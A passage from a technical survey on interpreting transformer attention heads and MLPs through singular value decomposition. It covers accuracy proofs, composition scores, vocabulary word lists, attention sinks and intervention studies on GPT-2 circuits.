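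The OV matrix, extended in the same way, implements the other half of the algorithm by copying the numbers the head attends to. Its diagonal entries, which link each number to its own logit, are on average about 22 higher than the other entries, and for every number above about 7 the diagonal entry is the largest in its row. Copying is unreliable only for the smallest numbers, and only about 0.01% of inputs consist entirely of those.

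For the input 40, 39, 39, 39, these average figures give 40 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention. That is enough for the model to output 40 if the head copies both numbers equally strongly. Position has almost no effect. When the researchers set the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero, accuracy was 99.93%.

SVD explained only where the head attends. The researchers identified the copying from the full OV matrix and found no shorter description of it. This is expected because a matrix that copied everything equally well would have equal singular values, so no direction would stand out. The head also has to pass 64 numbers through 32 dimensions, so the directions for different numbers must overlap.

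### From a reading to a proof

Gross and colleagues then used this description to prove lower bounds on the model's accuracy. Each proof consists of a calculation on the weights and a mathematical argument that the accuracy is at least the calculated value. Where the description doesn't specify something, they assume the worst case for accuracy.

| What the proof relies on | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved |
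|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate QK, OV and direct paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also, larger numbers get more attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also, one singular term for QK, with a tighter bound on the rest | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Also, one singular term for QK, with an SVD-only bound on the rest | 4 million | 28.4% |

The 95.3% proof relies on the head's output being a weighted average. If no single smaller number can make the model fail in a given situation, a mixture of smaller numbers can't either, so the calculation only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The shorter proofs save more work by treating all sufficiently small numbers alike and assuming the worst case among them.

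The drop to 28.4% shows how loosely a singular value bounds individual entries. After removing the first term, the largest remaining singular value is about 13. For a fixed attending number, the remainder could change the difference between two scaled scores by up to √2 · 13/√32 ≈ 3.2. The scores for numbers two apart differ by only about 2.5, so the calculation must allow for the head attending more to the smaller one. A tighter bound on the differences within each row recovers most of the loss. At this size, though, using the SVD doesn't make the proof shorter.

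Truncating the factors worked much worse than truncating their product. When the embedding, query and key matrices were each reduced to one singular term, the worst-case errors multiplied, and the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing.

Across the 151 models, proofs that used one singular term gave higher bounds when the ratio of the first singular value to the second was higher. In the type of proof where this trend was clearest, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation.

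The method that gave the 95.3% figure also works for longer inputs. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, it proved an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. Running a model on every possible input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations.

### Measuring whether two heads work together

Some mechanisms depend on communication between heads, which a model with one head doesn't have. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, develop only in models with at least two attention layers.

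Suppose a text mentions "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". A first-layer head at "urs" attends to the token before it and writes into the residual stream that this token was "D". When "D" appears again later, a second-layer head attends to the position whose previous token was "D", which is "urs", and copies that token. This requires the second head's keys to read the directions that the first head writes.

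Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrices of two such heads to get "virtual weights" that connect them directly. Their composition score measures the size of this product relative to its factors:

C = ‖M W_OV‖ / (‖M‖ ‖W_OV‖)

W_OV is the earlier head's OV matrix. M comes from the later head and depends on which of that head's inputs is being studied. It is the QK matrix for keys, the transpose of the QK matrix for queries, and the OV matrix for values. All norms are Frobenius norms, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

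The blog post *Thoughts on Formalizing Composition* rewrites the numerator using the SVDs of both matrices. If M has singular values σᵢ and read directions vᵢ, and W_OV has singular values τⱼ and write directions uⱼ, then

‖M W_OV‖² = Σᵢⱼ σᵢ² τⱼ² (vᵢᵀuⱼ)²

The score is high when the earlier head's strongest write directions overlap with the later head's strongest read directions. It is zero when M maps every possible output of the earlier head to zero.

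The baseline for the raw score is what unrelated heads would get. In a residual stream with d dimensions, the squared overlap of two random directions averages 1/d, so unrelated heads score about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for d = 768. A perfect match can score below 1. If two matrices of rank 64 have all their nonzero singular values equal and use the same directions, the score is 1/√64, or 0.125. The post describes a correction by Nick Turner and Jack Strand, who replace the denominator with the square root of Σᵢ σᵢ²τᵢ² so that a perfect match scores 1.

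Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked composition scores during the training of a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. Two first-layer heads eventually attended to the previous token, and two second-layer heads became induction heads. These heads began to compose between steps 900 and 6,500, but the attention pattern typical of induction heads appeared only between steps 8,500 and 17,000. In this model, the connection could therefore be seen forming in the weights before the behaviour was visible, although composition scores are much less dependable in larger models.

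### A shared subspace for copying

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, compared the main directions of two heads without weighting them by strength. Their model has two layers with one head each, no MLPs, a vocabulary of 64 tokens and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Its inputs are random tokens in which a segment of 10 to 19 tokens appears twice, and the model has to predict the second copy. To test whether it had learned the rule, they used segments of 25 tokens and changed the token frequencies from those in training.

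The subspace-matching score compares the top 10 write directions of the first head's OV matrix with the top 10 directions that the second head's QK matrix reads at the attended position. If the columns of U and V are these two sets of directions, the score is the largest singular value of UᵀV, which equals the cosine of the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Rotating the directions within either subspace doesn't change the score, so near-ties among the top 10 singular values don't affect it.

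Around step 2,000, the score rose sharply and the error on the unfamiliar sequences fell at the same time. The rise is more informative than the level, since two random 10-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space would have a score of roughly 0.7. The researchers got similar results with ranks of 5, 15 and 20 and with a version that averages over the whole subspace. Because the model uses rotary position encoding, they repeated the measurement at distances of 5 to 20, which made little difference.

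One model was trained on repeated segments drawn from a pool of only 100. It memorised those segments and failed on new ones, and its weight measurements during training looked very different from those of the models that learned to copy.

Song and colleagues did not alter the shared subspace in this small model, so its sudden appearance there is only a correlation. They did alter the shared subspace in GPT-2 and several larger pretrained models. They stacked the QK matrices of selected induction heads and used SVD to find the main directions that these heads read at attended positions. They kept 50 directions in GPT-2 and about 5% of the residual stream's dimensions in the other models. They then edited the quarter of all heads that behaved most like induction heads. Removing these directions from the heads' QK matrices greatly reduced accuracy at copying random sequences, while removing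 everything else from those matrices reduced it only mildly. This is evidence that the subspace as a whole matters for copying, but it does not show that any single direction in it has a meaning of its own.

In a second test, swapping QK matrices among induction heads did little harm, but replacing them with the QK matrices of other heads did much more. This suggests that the induction heads read roughly the same information.

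### Heads that compare or subtract

An SVD is less useful for a head that treats many directions alike. Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, trained a three-layer model with MLPs on sequences that follow the rule

aₙ = c·aₙ₋₁ + d

Each aₙ is a vector of 40 numbers, and the model has to work out c and d from the earlier vectors. In the last layer, the QK matrices resembled the identity matrix and the OV matrices resembled its negative. A head with an identity QK matrix scores each position by the dot product of its residual vector with the current one, so it attends to similar vectors, and a negative identity OV matrix then subtracts them.

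To test this reading, Bhargav and Gu replaced the QK matrices of five of the eight last-layer heads. They drew a random query matrix and used its pseudoinverse for the keys, so the product projects onto a random 64-dimensional subspace of the 128-dimensional residual stream. This projection is as close to the identity as a rank-64 matrix can be. The model's mean squared error stayed at 0.0001. All 64 nonzero singular values of the replacement equal 1, so an SVD would return arbitrary directions, even though the matrix's function is easy to describe.

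The unchanged error is weaker evidence than it seems, because the error isn't very sensitive to changes in the heads. Replacing the middle-layer heads' outputs with their averages only raised it to 0.0002. The researchers also don't report replacing the last-layer QK matrices with something unlike the identity, which would have shown whether the attention pattern matters at all. Their account of the whole algorithm, in which the first layer overshoots and the last layer corrects the overshoot, is a conjecture.

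Singular values can't distinguish copying from subtracting, because the identity matrix and its negative have the same singular values. They differ in whether each left singular vector u points the same way as its right singular vector v or the opposite way. Eigenvalues are positive for copying and negative for subtracting, so Bhargav and Gu use the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. Adhikari uses the same measure for small models of the task with John and Mary.

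Adhikari's simplest successful model has one layer with two heads and no MLP. Its vocabulary of six names and two markers allows only 60 inputs, and the model gets all of them right. The first head writes roughly the sum of the two names' directions. The second writes roughly the correct name's direction minus the wrong one's, so adding the two outputs mostly cancels the wrong name. The eigenvalues of the OV matrices are consistent with this, since the first head's indicate copying and half of the second head's have negative real parts.

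The QK eigenvalues are harder to interpret because they come from a matrix that covers tokens but leaves out position. When Adhikari gave all the names the same averaged embedding, the first head attended to the same places as before, so its attention must depend mainly on position, which the eigenvalues and singular values of the token matrix don't measure.

In a version with two layers of one head each, Adhikari measured composition by removing the first layer's output from one of the second head's inputs at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% when the output was removed from the queries, 93% from the values and 27% from the keys. Looking only for the key connection typical of induction heads would have missed most of this circuit.

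SVD can recover part of an algorithm almost exactly in these models, but they are unusually favourable cases. Each learned a single task, and Adhikari's was trained on every possible input. The head that finds the largest number attends to tokens based only on their size, so one pair of singular directions is enough. A head in a language model may have to respond to many overlapping features. A small model's solution may also differ from a language model's, as Adhikari's two heads differ from the longer chain in GPT-2 small.

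## Reading trained heads through the vocabulary

Researchers have mostly interpreted the weights of trained language models by translating them into words and judging whether the words made sense. The earliest such test measured only whether a head copies.

### From copying scores to words

Elhage and colleagues look for copying heads in the eigenvalues of the OV circuit. An eigenvector of this matrix is a mixture of tokens, and if its eigenvalue is positive, attending to the mixture raises the logits of the same mixture. Bhargav and Gu used a copying score on their small models that equals the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values.

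The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals the sum of its diagonal entries, so the numerator is the total amount by which tokens raise their own logits. This total can be misleading. Suppose there are two tokens, and attending to either raises its own logit by 1 and the other's by 2. The eigenvalues are 3 and −1, which gives a fairly high copying score of 0.5, even though the head always gives the larger boost to the token it did not attend to.

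A copying score also reveals little about a head that doesn't copy. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar et al., 2022) proposed expressing all of a transformer's weights in terms of tokens. The unembedding turns a residual vector x into token scores W_U x, and because there are far more tokens than dimensions, some matrix L turns those scores back into x. Any matrix M that acts on x can therefore be rewritten as ML, which acts on token scores. This turns an OV matrix into a table of how strongly each token promotes each other token, and a QK matrix into a table of which tokens attend to which.

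This rewriting is possible for random weights too, so it isn't evidence that the tables mean anything. People can read only the top of a list of 50,000 tokens, and with an exact inverse, those top tokens represented the original vector poorly. Dar and colleagues instead used the transposed embedding matrix, which isn't an exact inverse but kept more of the vector in the top tokens.

They had better evidence from experiments. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on film reviews and translated the weight changes into vocabulary, they got words that express opinions about films. They also used the vocabulary to transfer the weights of a fine-tuned review classifier to a different model that had not been fine-tuned. In 30% of cases, the result reached 70% accuracy on film reviews without further training. So the translation preserves some of the information the model uses, but usually loses too much for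 the transfer to work.

For attention heads, Dar and colleagues also read each column of W_O and the matching row of W_V separately. Unlike the singular directions of the product W_O W_V, these vectors depend on how the product is split into factors, which is arbitrary.

### Word lists from singular directions

Beren Millidge and Sid Black, working at the AI safety company Conjecture in 2022, combined the two ideas. They had found that the word lists of single MLP neurons mostly lacked a common theme, and they suspected that directions would be better units. Their procedure is short:

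1. Compute the SVD of a head's OV matrix or of one of an MLP's two matrices.
2. Keep the singular vectors that have as many entries as the residual stream.
3. Multiply each one by the unembedding and list the highest-scoring tokens.
4. Flip the sign and list the tokens at the other end.

Both sets of singular vectors of an OV matrix have the right length. Millidge and Black generally used the right-hand set, which holds the write directions if the matrix acts on row vectors. They worked mainly with GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. These are the themes they saw in four heads of layer 22:

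| Head | Themes of its word lists |
|---|---|
| 3 | fire and ice, water and rain, killing and the undead, dogs and other animals |
| 8 | countries, cities and other places, and in one list computer operating systems |
| 10 | writing, recordings, newspapers and reading, social media |
| 15 | playing, musicians and theatre, organisations and teams |

Head 10 is typical of the findings, with directions that divide up one broad subject. Head 3 has no overall subject, but most of its lists are clear. One of its directions has fire at one end and ice at the other. Other heads are much less readable, with lists of punctuation or of words with no evident connection.

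The first direction has the largest singular value, but it nearly always reveals little about the head. One end lists the most common tokens, such as "the" and "and", and the other lists the rarest.

As a control, Millidge and Black decomposed matrices of random numbers and found no themes. So the unembedding doesn't produce sensible lists from just any direction, and training must have aligned these heads with the vocabulary. The control doesn't show whether each direction is one the head uses separately, because near-ties between singular values could have mixed several such directions together.

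*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) extends the method beyond language models by applying it to OV matrices in CLIP, a model that links images to text.

### Counting the readable directions

Nobody counted the readable directions in the OV matrices. Labelling 50 directions for every head in GPT-2 medium would mean 19,200 lists, which Millidge and Black estimated would take 100 hours. Their evidence about attention heads therefore consists of examples and impressions, and all their percentages are for MLPs.

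They first labelled 40 directions by hand for each of the 24 MLP input matrices in GPT-2 medium, 960 in total, in about six hours. They counted a direction as readable if roughly 70% to 80% of its top tokens fitted one theme, and rejected lists with two clear themes and most borderline cases. They then used GPT-3 to label the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, medium and large. They prompted it once to propose a common theme and again to check whether that theme fitted, and counted a direction only if it passed both steps.

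| | Hand labels | GPT-3 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices | MLP input, one model | MLP input and output, three models |
| From early to late layers | almost steady rise | from about 40–50% readable to 80–90% |
| From strong to weak directions | first one unreadable, middle ones best, then a decline | level at about 70–80% |

With both methods, clear themes were rare in the first five or so layers, where more of the lists concerned grammar or spelling, such as adverbs ending in "-ly" or fragments of split words. GPT-3's counts also dipped slightly in the last layers.

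The human and GPT-3 labels differ on rank, which Millidge and Black called a major inconsistency. The prompt may be part of the cause. One of the worked examples they gave GPT-3 was a list of very common words and punctuation marks, with the answer that most of them were prepositions. The first singular direction produces this kind of list, and the human labellers had rejected it. GPT-3 also labelled fewer directions, which may have been too few to make the decline obvious.

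Neither set of labels is very reliable. Millidge and Black did the hand labelling themselves, and later sometimes preferred GPT-3's answer to their own. GPT-3 tended to invent themes. If an example in the prompt was about fire, it tended to give fire as a theme even where it didn't fit. The second prompt reduced this bias but also rejected some good answers. Running the random matrices through the same two prompts would have shown how often GPT-3 reports a theme when there is none.

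A word list leaves out part of the direction it describes, and an experiment by Millidge and Black gives an idea of how much. They tried to search the weights by turning a few words into a vector and looking for singular directions close to it. When the words were a direction's own top tokens, the vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with that direction, so it accounted for about a quarter of the direction's squared length.

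### Deleting the fire direction

We can also use a word list to predict what removing a direction will do. If a direction in head 3 promotes "fire", removing its term σuvᵀ from the OV matrix should make "fire" less likely.

Millidge and Black tested this on a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire". Deleting the fire direction lowered the word's log-probability considerably more than deleting the head's other directions did. Deleting the direction they had labelled "ice" raised it, as expected if ice and fire are opposites in this head.

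The test is fairly easy to pass. Few computations follow layer 22, so most of what a head writes there goes straight to the unembedding, and the word list was itself computed by multiplying the direction by the unembedding. The experiment does show that this prompt contains some of the matching read direction, with the right sign, but this evidence comes from one prompt and one word.

Deleting a single direction rarely changed the model's output. Many heads and MLPs contribute to the same prediction, so the predicted word often stayed likely without any one of them. Millidge and Black thought a reliable edit would need to remove many directions together.

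### Why queries and keys are hard to read

The same procedure worked much less well on QK matrices. Millidge and Black guessed that these matrices deal with grammar and position more than with meaning. An induction head, for example, works the same way whatever the token is.

The algebra gives another reason to expect problems when reading heads through the vocabulary. An induction head's keys read information that an earlier head wrote, such as "the token before this one was D". The earlier head can write this information in any direction the later head can read, and that direction need not resemble the unembedding row for "D". A resemblance would probably be unhelpful, because it would make the model more likely to output "D" immediately.

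In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) examined the vectors inside heads as GPT-2 medium processed 100 factual prompts that it answers correctly. They translated the vectors into tokens and measured how many of the top 50 two vectors shared. Value vectors translated directly shared none with the layer's output. After multiplication by W_O, they did share some, and the overlap grew in deeper layers until it dropped near the end. This is a good reason to translate only the output of the whole OV product.

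Queries and keys shared almost no tokens, and keys shared almost none with the values they select. Using the QK product to map them into the residual stream's space did not change this. For comparison, two random sets of 50 tokens overlap by 0.1% on average, and the token lists from two random vectors overlap by 0.2%.

Katz and Belinkov offer two explanations. Queries and keys may live in a space that the unembedding can't translate, since the model never adds them to the residual stream. Or a head's function may be to link different subjects, for example with keys about sport and values about the weather. They found one case that fits the second explanation. In GPT-2 small, a head that lowers the probability of "Mary" in the sentence about John and Mary attends most strongly to a key that translates to "Mary".

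Their measurement can't distinguish between the two, because a head that attends from "capital" to names of countries would show no overlap between queries and keys even if both lists were clear. They also measured vectors from particular prompts, not singular directions. The evidence that QK singular directions are hard to read is therefore still mostly Millidge and Black's impressions.

### Pairing inputs with outputs

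A list of output words leaves out half of what an OV matrix does. Extended to the vocabulary on both sides, the matrix is

W_U W_O W_V W_E = Σᵢ σᵢ (W_U uᵢ)(vᵢᵀ W_E)

Each term combines a list of output words, W_U uᵢ, with a list of input words, vᵢᵀ W_E. If a head maps every country to its capital with equal strength, its singular values are nearly equal, and each write direction could be a mixture of capitals. The lists would clearly be about capitals, but none would show that France leads to Paris.

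Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, criticise Millidge and Black for ignoring these input–output pairs. Their method, MAPS, uses the full table without an SVD. They collect pairs of tokens that share a relation, such as countries and their capitals, and check whether the second token in each pair is among the top 10 that the head promotes in response to the first. (They allow the top 25 in Llama 3.1, which has a larger vocabulary, and are stricter about copying.) If at least 15% of the pairs pass, the head counts as implementing the relation. In most models, they start by passing the token embeddings through the first MLP, because later heads never receive raw embeddings.

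The test covered 20 relations in six models with up to 70 billion parameters. In GPT-2 xl, 250 of the 1,200 heads implemented at least one relation, compared with 5 when the OV matrices were replaced with random ones of the same mean and spread. In the other five models, no random matrix implemented any. This control is stricter than inspecting a few random word lists, but matrices of independent random numbers lack the low rank of real OV matrices.

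The scores also matched what heads did on text. Elhelo and Geva gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts such as "This is a document about England" and translated each head's actual output into words. For most relations, the correlation between the score from the weights and the score from the outputs was between 0.71 and 0.95 when the head could attend only to the word in question. It was about 0.45 for matching products to companies and occupations to workplaces. Some correlations were lower with normal attention, and the one for matching a word to its last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36, so the surrounding text can change what a head does.

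They then removed the heads with the highest scores for a relation and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of other heads. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B, an open model made for research:

| Relation | Accuracy of full model | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Year to the following year | 92% | 0% | 87% |
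| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% |

Removing these heads cut accuracy by at least 32% of its original value on every relation the model could already handle, compared with at most 13% for random heads. Performance on unrelated tasks fell by up to a third, so some of the removed heads had other uses. The researchers removed up to 150 heads at a time in this model, so this is good evidence about groups of heads but weaker evidence about any one of them. The drops were often smaller in the two Llama models.

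To read a head without choosing a relation first, they took the 30 tokens that its OV matrix stretches most, listed the five tokens each one promotes, and asked GPT-4o to look for a pattern. It found one in 62% of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. The share was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers and 20% to 60% in the earliest and last layers. In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. Millidge and Black found something similar to the low early-layer figures for MLPs, using a different method and labeller.

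*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (ICML 2026) uses both singular vectors from each term of the decomposition to study the MLPs of GPT-2 models. It calls each term a detector–effector unit, in which one vector detects a pattern in the input and the other is what the matrix outputs in response. It also estimates how much each unit contributes directly to a prediction, which a word list can't show. The paper reports that its method finds the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an auxiliary model. However, only the vectors in the residual stream's space can be turned into words.

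### What the unembedding adds and hides

A word list depends on the unembedding as well as on the direction being read. We can see how by giving the unembedding its own SVD, with singular values s_k, token lists a_k and residual stream directions b_k:

W_U u = Σ_k s_k (b_kᵀu) a_k

The list for u is a mixture of the unembedding's own lists, each multiplied by s_k. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) found that the two largest values of s_k are 135 and 23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 410 and 107 in Gemma-2-2B, and 22 and 11 in GPT-OSS-120B. So if a direction in the Qwen model contains equal amounts of b₁ and b₂, b₁ contributes almost six times as much to the scores.

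Cancedda (2024) points out in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* that the first direction of LLaMa 2's unembedding, b₁, closely tracks how common a token is. If GPT-2 is similar, this would help explain why Millidge and Black kept finding lists of common and rare words. A modest component along b₁ is enough for frequency to dominate a singular direction's token list.

Normalisation may contribute too. Dar and colleagues left it out because they said it changes only the length of a vector, and Millidge and Black's procedure also omits it. But Katz and Belinkov found that it changes which words rank highest. In layer 15 of GPT-2 medium, the ten highest-ranked tokens before normalisation included "the", "not" and "a". Normalisation replaced these with "subsidiaries", "downtown" and "Redmond". Without the final normalisation, the translation gave words that seemed unrelated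 to the text.

Directions with the smallest singular values barely affect the logits. Cancedda calls the lowest 5% of directions "dark"; in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMa 2, these are 256 of 5,120. Some heads and MLPs still write mostly to these dark directions.

Dark directions are used mainly for attention sinks. A head's attention weights must add up to one even when it has nothing useful to attend to, so the model puts the excess attention on the first token. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the MLP in layer 3 writes a very large and almost entirely dark vector at that position, and later heads use it to find the sink. Because the vector is dark, it barely affects the next-token prediction.

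Cancedda confirmed this by removing parts of the residual stream. Removing the dark directions did a lot of damage, and sometimes the model produced only repetitive nonsense. Removing them at the first token alone was enough to raise the loss sharply. When Cancedda instead swapped the dark parts of two texts at every position except the first, the loss no longer rose sharply. With the dark directions left in place, removing a quarter of all directions after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

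A word list can mislead because ranking tokens discards the size of their scores. Even a direction u that is almost invisible to the unembedding has some token at the top of its list. If 99.9% of its squared length is invisible, the list comes entirely from the remaining 0.1% and may still look coherent. Comparing the length of W_U u with that for random directions would reveal the problem.

### Reading the unembedding of newer models

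Miyashita's study decomposes only the unembedding and no attention or MLP weights, so it doesn't update Millidge and Black's method, though it is sometimes taken to. The token lists a_k can be read directly because each already has one entry per token. They show which tokens the final layer treats alike, but not what any head does.

The lists differ widely between models. GPT-OSS-120B has one for software terms such as "Arguments" and "Dependencies", and another for capitalised words found in technical specifications. Gemma-2-2B has French plural adjectives, and adverbs such as "obviously" and "inevitably". Several of the strongest lists in Qwen2.5-1.5B consist of Korean characters with no shared meaning.

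Miyashita measures coherence as the average cosine similarity between the unembedding rows of a list's top 20 tokens. This score is a poor guide to meaning. The Korean lists score between 0.62 and 0.66, while a GPT-OSS list of recognisable category nouns scores 0.10. The measure is also biased towards strong directions, because the top tokens for a direction all have a large component along it, which alone makes their rows more similar.

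In Gemma-2-2B, the first list consists of words printed with the long s, a letter form that English printers gave up around 1800. Miyashita concludes that Gemma's training data included many old books. Token frequency could be a simpler explanation. If the first direction tracks frequency here as it does in LLaMa 2, one end will list common tokens and the other rare ones. The sign that the software returns is arbitrary, so Gemma's archaic spellings could be the rare end, while the first list in GPT-OSS, with "the", "and" and punctuation, looks like the common end. However, frequency alone wouldn't explain why archaic spellings also dominate Gemma's fifth direction.

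The same caution applies to comparing models before and after instruction training. Gemma's lists hardly changed, but in Qwen some lists of brackets and punctuation became lists of words in several languages. Miyashita attributes this to training having reassigned those directions. However, Qwen's second to twentieth singular values decline only from 23 to 14, so a small change to the weights could mix neighbouring directions. A flipped sign would also replace one list with another. Comparing the whole subspaces, or at least both ends of each direction, would help distinguish these explanations.

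### When a list predicts an effect

In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) tested whether a word list predicts what a direction does to the output. They added a write direction to the residual stream of the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B and averaged the change in the next-token logits over up to eight short texts. They then ranked the tokens by this change and compared the result with the ranking from the unembedding. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the unembedding predicts the order exactly.

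| Layers | Directions from MLPs | Directions from attention |
|---|---|---|
| First six | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 18 to 24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| Last | 0.91 | 0.75 |

In the early MLPs, the list is almost unrelated to the effect. The later layers transform the direction before it reaches the output, and a list from the plain unembedding doesn't account for this, though some lenses do. Even the last attention layer has an MLP after it, which may be why its correlation is lower than that MLP's. The correlations also cover the whole vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so a middling value doesn't guarantee that the ten or twenty words a person reads are the right ones.

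The directions in this test came from a variant of SVD in which Manvi and Tajreen cut each matrix into blocks of input columns and decompose each block separately. They report that these directions capture far more of the matrix's output on real text. In the attention output of layer 18, for example, the average direction captured about 38% of the squared output, compared with 10% for an SVD of the whole matrix. But the comparison favours the blocks, because directions from different blocks can overlap and the same output can then be counted several times. Directions from a single SVD are perpendicular, so their shares can't add up to more than 100%. With the default settings there are eight of them, which limits their average to 12.5%. The block directions may still be useful to read, but some of them may describe the same thing.

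The test also adds the direction whether or not the model would have written it. So even a correlation of 0.91 supports only the conditional claim that these tokens gain if the component writes along u. For an attention head near the output, a coherent token list is good evidence for that claim. But the list doesn't show which inputs trigger the direction, how often those inputs occur, whether other heads would compensate if the direction were absent, or whether the direction is a single feature of the model. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, note that several recent studies had assumed that singular vectors match features without a sound justification.

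An incoherent token list is even harder to interpret, because the direction may be unimportant, or it may encode position, maintain an attention sink, or carry information that only a later head uses.

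## Testing singular directions by intervention

A singular direction can have a clear theme and still have no effect on a model's answer. Researchers test for an effect by changing the direction while the model runs and measuring how the output changes.

Deleting a direction shows whether it is necessary, while deleting everything else shows whether that direction is enough. The results can differ when several heads do the same job, because any one of them may be enough but none is necessary. Millidge and Black deleted their "fire" direction on only one prompt. Later studies use hundreds of prompts, mostly from the indirect object identification task, which uses versions of the sentence about John and Mary.

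### Why whole-head scores miss connections

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) starts from the circuit that earlier researchers found for this task in GPT-2 small. A duplicate-token head attends from the second "John" back to the first and writes a signal marking the name as a repeat. Inhibition heads read this signal and write another at the end of the sentence, which makes a mover head attend less to "John" and so copy "Mary" instead. The mover head is labelled 9.9, which means the tenth head of the tenth layer, because layers and heads are numbered from zero.

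The composition score uses two heads' weights to measure how strongly the later head reads what the earlier one writes. It was often no higher for these heads than for random pairs, even though these heads are known to communicate.

The algebra suggests why. Suppose the earlier head has singular values τⱼ and write directions uⱼ, and M is the matrix with which the later head reads. Scoring each of the earlier head's singular terms separately gives

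Cⱼ = ‖M uⱼ‖ / ‖M‖

The score C of the whole head is then a weighted average:

C² = Σⱼ τⱼ² Cⱼ² / Σⱼ τⱼ²

For example, suppose one of a head's 64 terms scores 0.3, the others each score 0.04, and all the singular values are equal. The whole head scores about 0.055, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between heads. A term's own singular value cancels out of Cⱼ, so a weak term can score as high as a strong one.

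Merullo and colleagues scored the terms separately and found large outliers. In inhibition head 8.6, one term's score with the mover head was five standard deviations above the average for that head's terms. The other three inhibition heads also had one dominant term each, and two terms stood out in the duplicate-token head's connection to the inhibition heads. The researchers call these connections communication channels.

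They found no such outlier between a previous-token head and an induction head. The channel between these heads may use more than one or two dimensions, since Song and colleagues kept 50 directions to describe what GPT-2's induction heads read.

The researchers also used the scores to find much of the rest of the circuit from one term of an inhibition head, without running the model. However, they already knew which term to start from and which heads to expect.

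### Changing the signal in a channel

To test the channels, Merullo and colleagues measured the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". This inhibition score averages about 0.7 in the unmodified model. Setting the singular value of an inhibition head's best-connected term to zero lowered the score by 7% to 14% in most cases, although editing head 7.3 alone had little effect. Each edit removes only one of 64 terms from one of four heads that do similar work.

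The opposite test, keeping only one term in each inhibition head, gave a clearer result. The score was 0.3, a little under half its normal value, with the best-connected term, and 0.04 with the term that had the largest singular value. So the strongest directions in these heads contribute almost nothing to this task, and anyone who looked only at those directions would have missed the channel.

Each term writes along a single line, so the researchers could also replace a head's whole output with a chosen multiple of one write direction. They did this on 200 prompts, half with the correct name first and half with it second. For one term of head 8.10, multiples of one sign made the mover head avoid the first name and those of the other sign made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was correct. The direction therefore encodes the position of the name to avoid rather than the name itself.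 A list of vocabulary words would be unlikely to reveal this. Random heads and other terms did not have this effect.

Interventions like this can mislead. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a "subspace illusion", in which changing activations along a direction alters the output through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. For example, a direction may combine a part that varies between prompts but has no effect with a part that has an effect but normally stays constant. Copying a value along this direction from one prompt to another changes the second part, so the direction appears to have carried the information all along.

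To check for this, Merullo and colleagues copied the values along the inhibition directions between minimally different prompts. This removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name, and the model switched to the other name in 35% of cases. The figures were 111.5% and 45.1% for a direction that Makelov and colleagues had optimised for this purpose, and −8% and 0% for their baseline. The directions found in the weights did nearly as well as the optimised one, which makes the illusion a less likely explanation.

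The same channel also affects a task in which the prompt lists several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must name the missing one. A single inhibition direction could move the mover head's attention only to the first or last object. Combining three directions gave a three-dimensional space in which different regions corresponded to different positions in the list. These regions became small and fragmented at around nine or ten objects, which may be one reason the model does badly on long lists.

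Setting the values along the three directions to a suitable region raised accuracy on lists of three objects from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. But the researchers chose the region using the position of the correct answer, so the intervention isn't a way to improve the model in practice. It does show that the channel can carry this information and that the rest of the model can use it.

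Merullo and colleagues also tried to find a new connection from the weights alone. Of the heads not already known to affect the mover head, head 8.3 had the strongest connection to it. Head 8.3 attends to words that could plausibly come next, so it attends to "pork" much more from "eating" than from "drinking". When they added a multiple of head 8.3's write direction to the residual stream, the mover head's attention to these words rose slightly on average, but inconsistently. They had found a connection from the weights but could not tell what it was for.

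Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2 small. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the researchers found one inhibition head, which also worked mainly through a single term. They could not calculate query and key composition scores for models with rotary position encoding, because the QK matrix in those models depends on the distance between tokens.

### Learning which directions a task needs

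Ahmad and colleagues searched all of GPT-2 small for the directions that a task requires, rather than starting from a known connection. They decomposed every QK matrix, every OV matrix and both matrices of every MLP, and gave each singular direction a mask m between 0 and 1. They then trained the masks while keeping the model's weights fixed.

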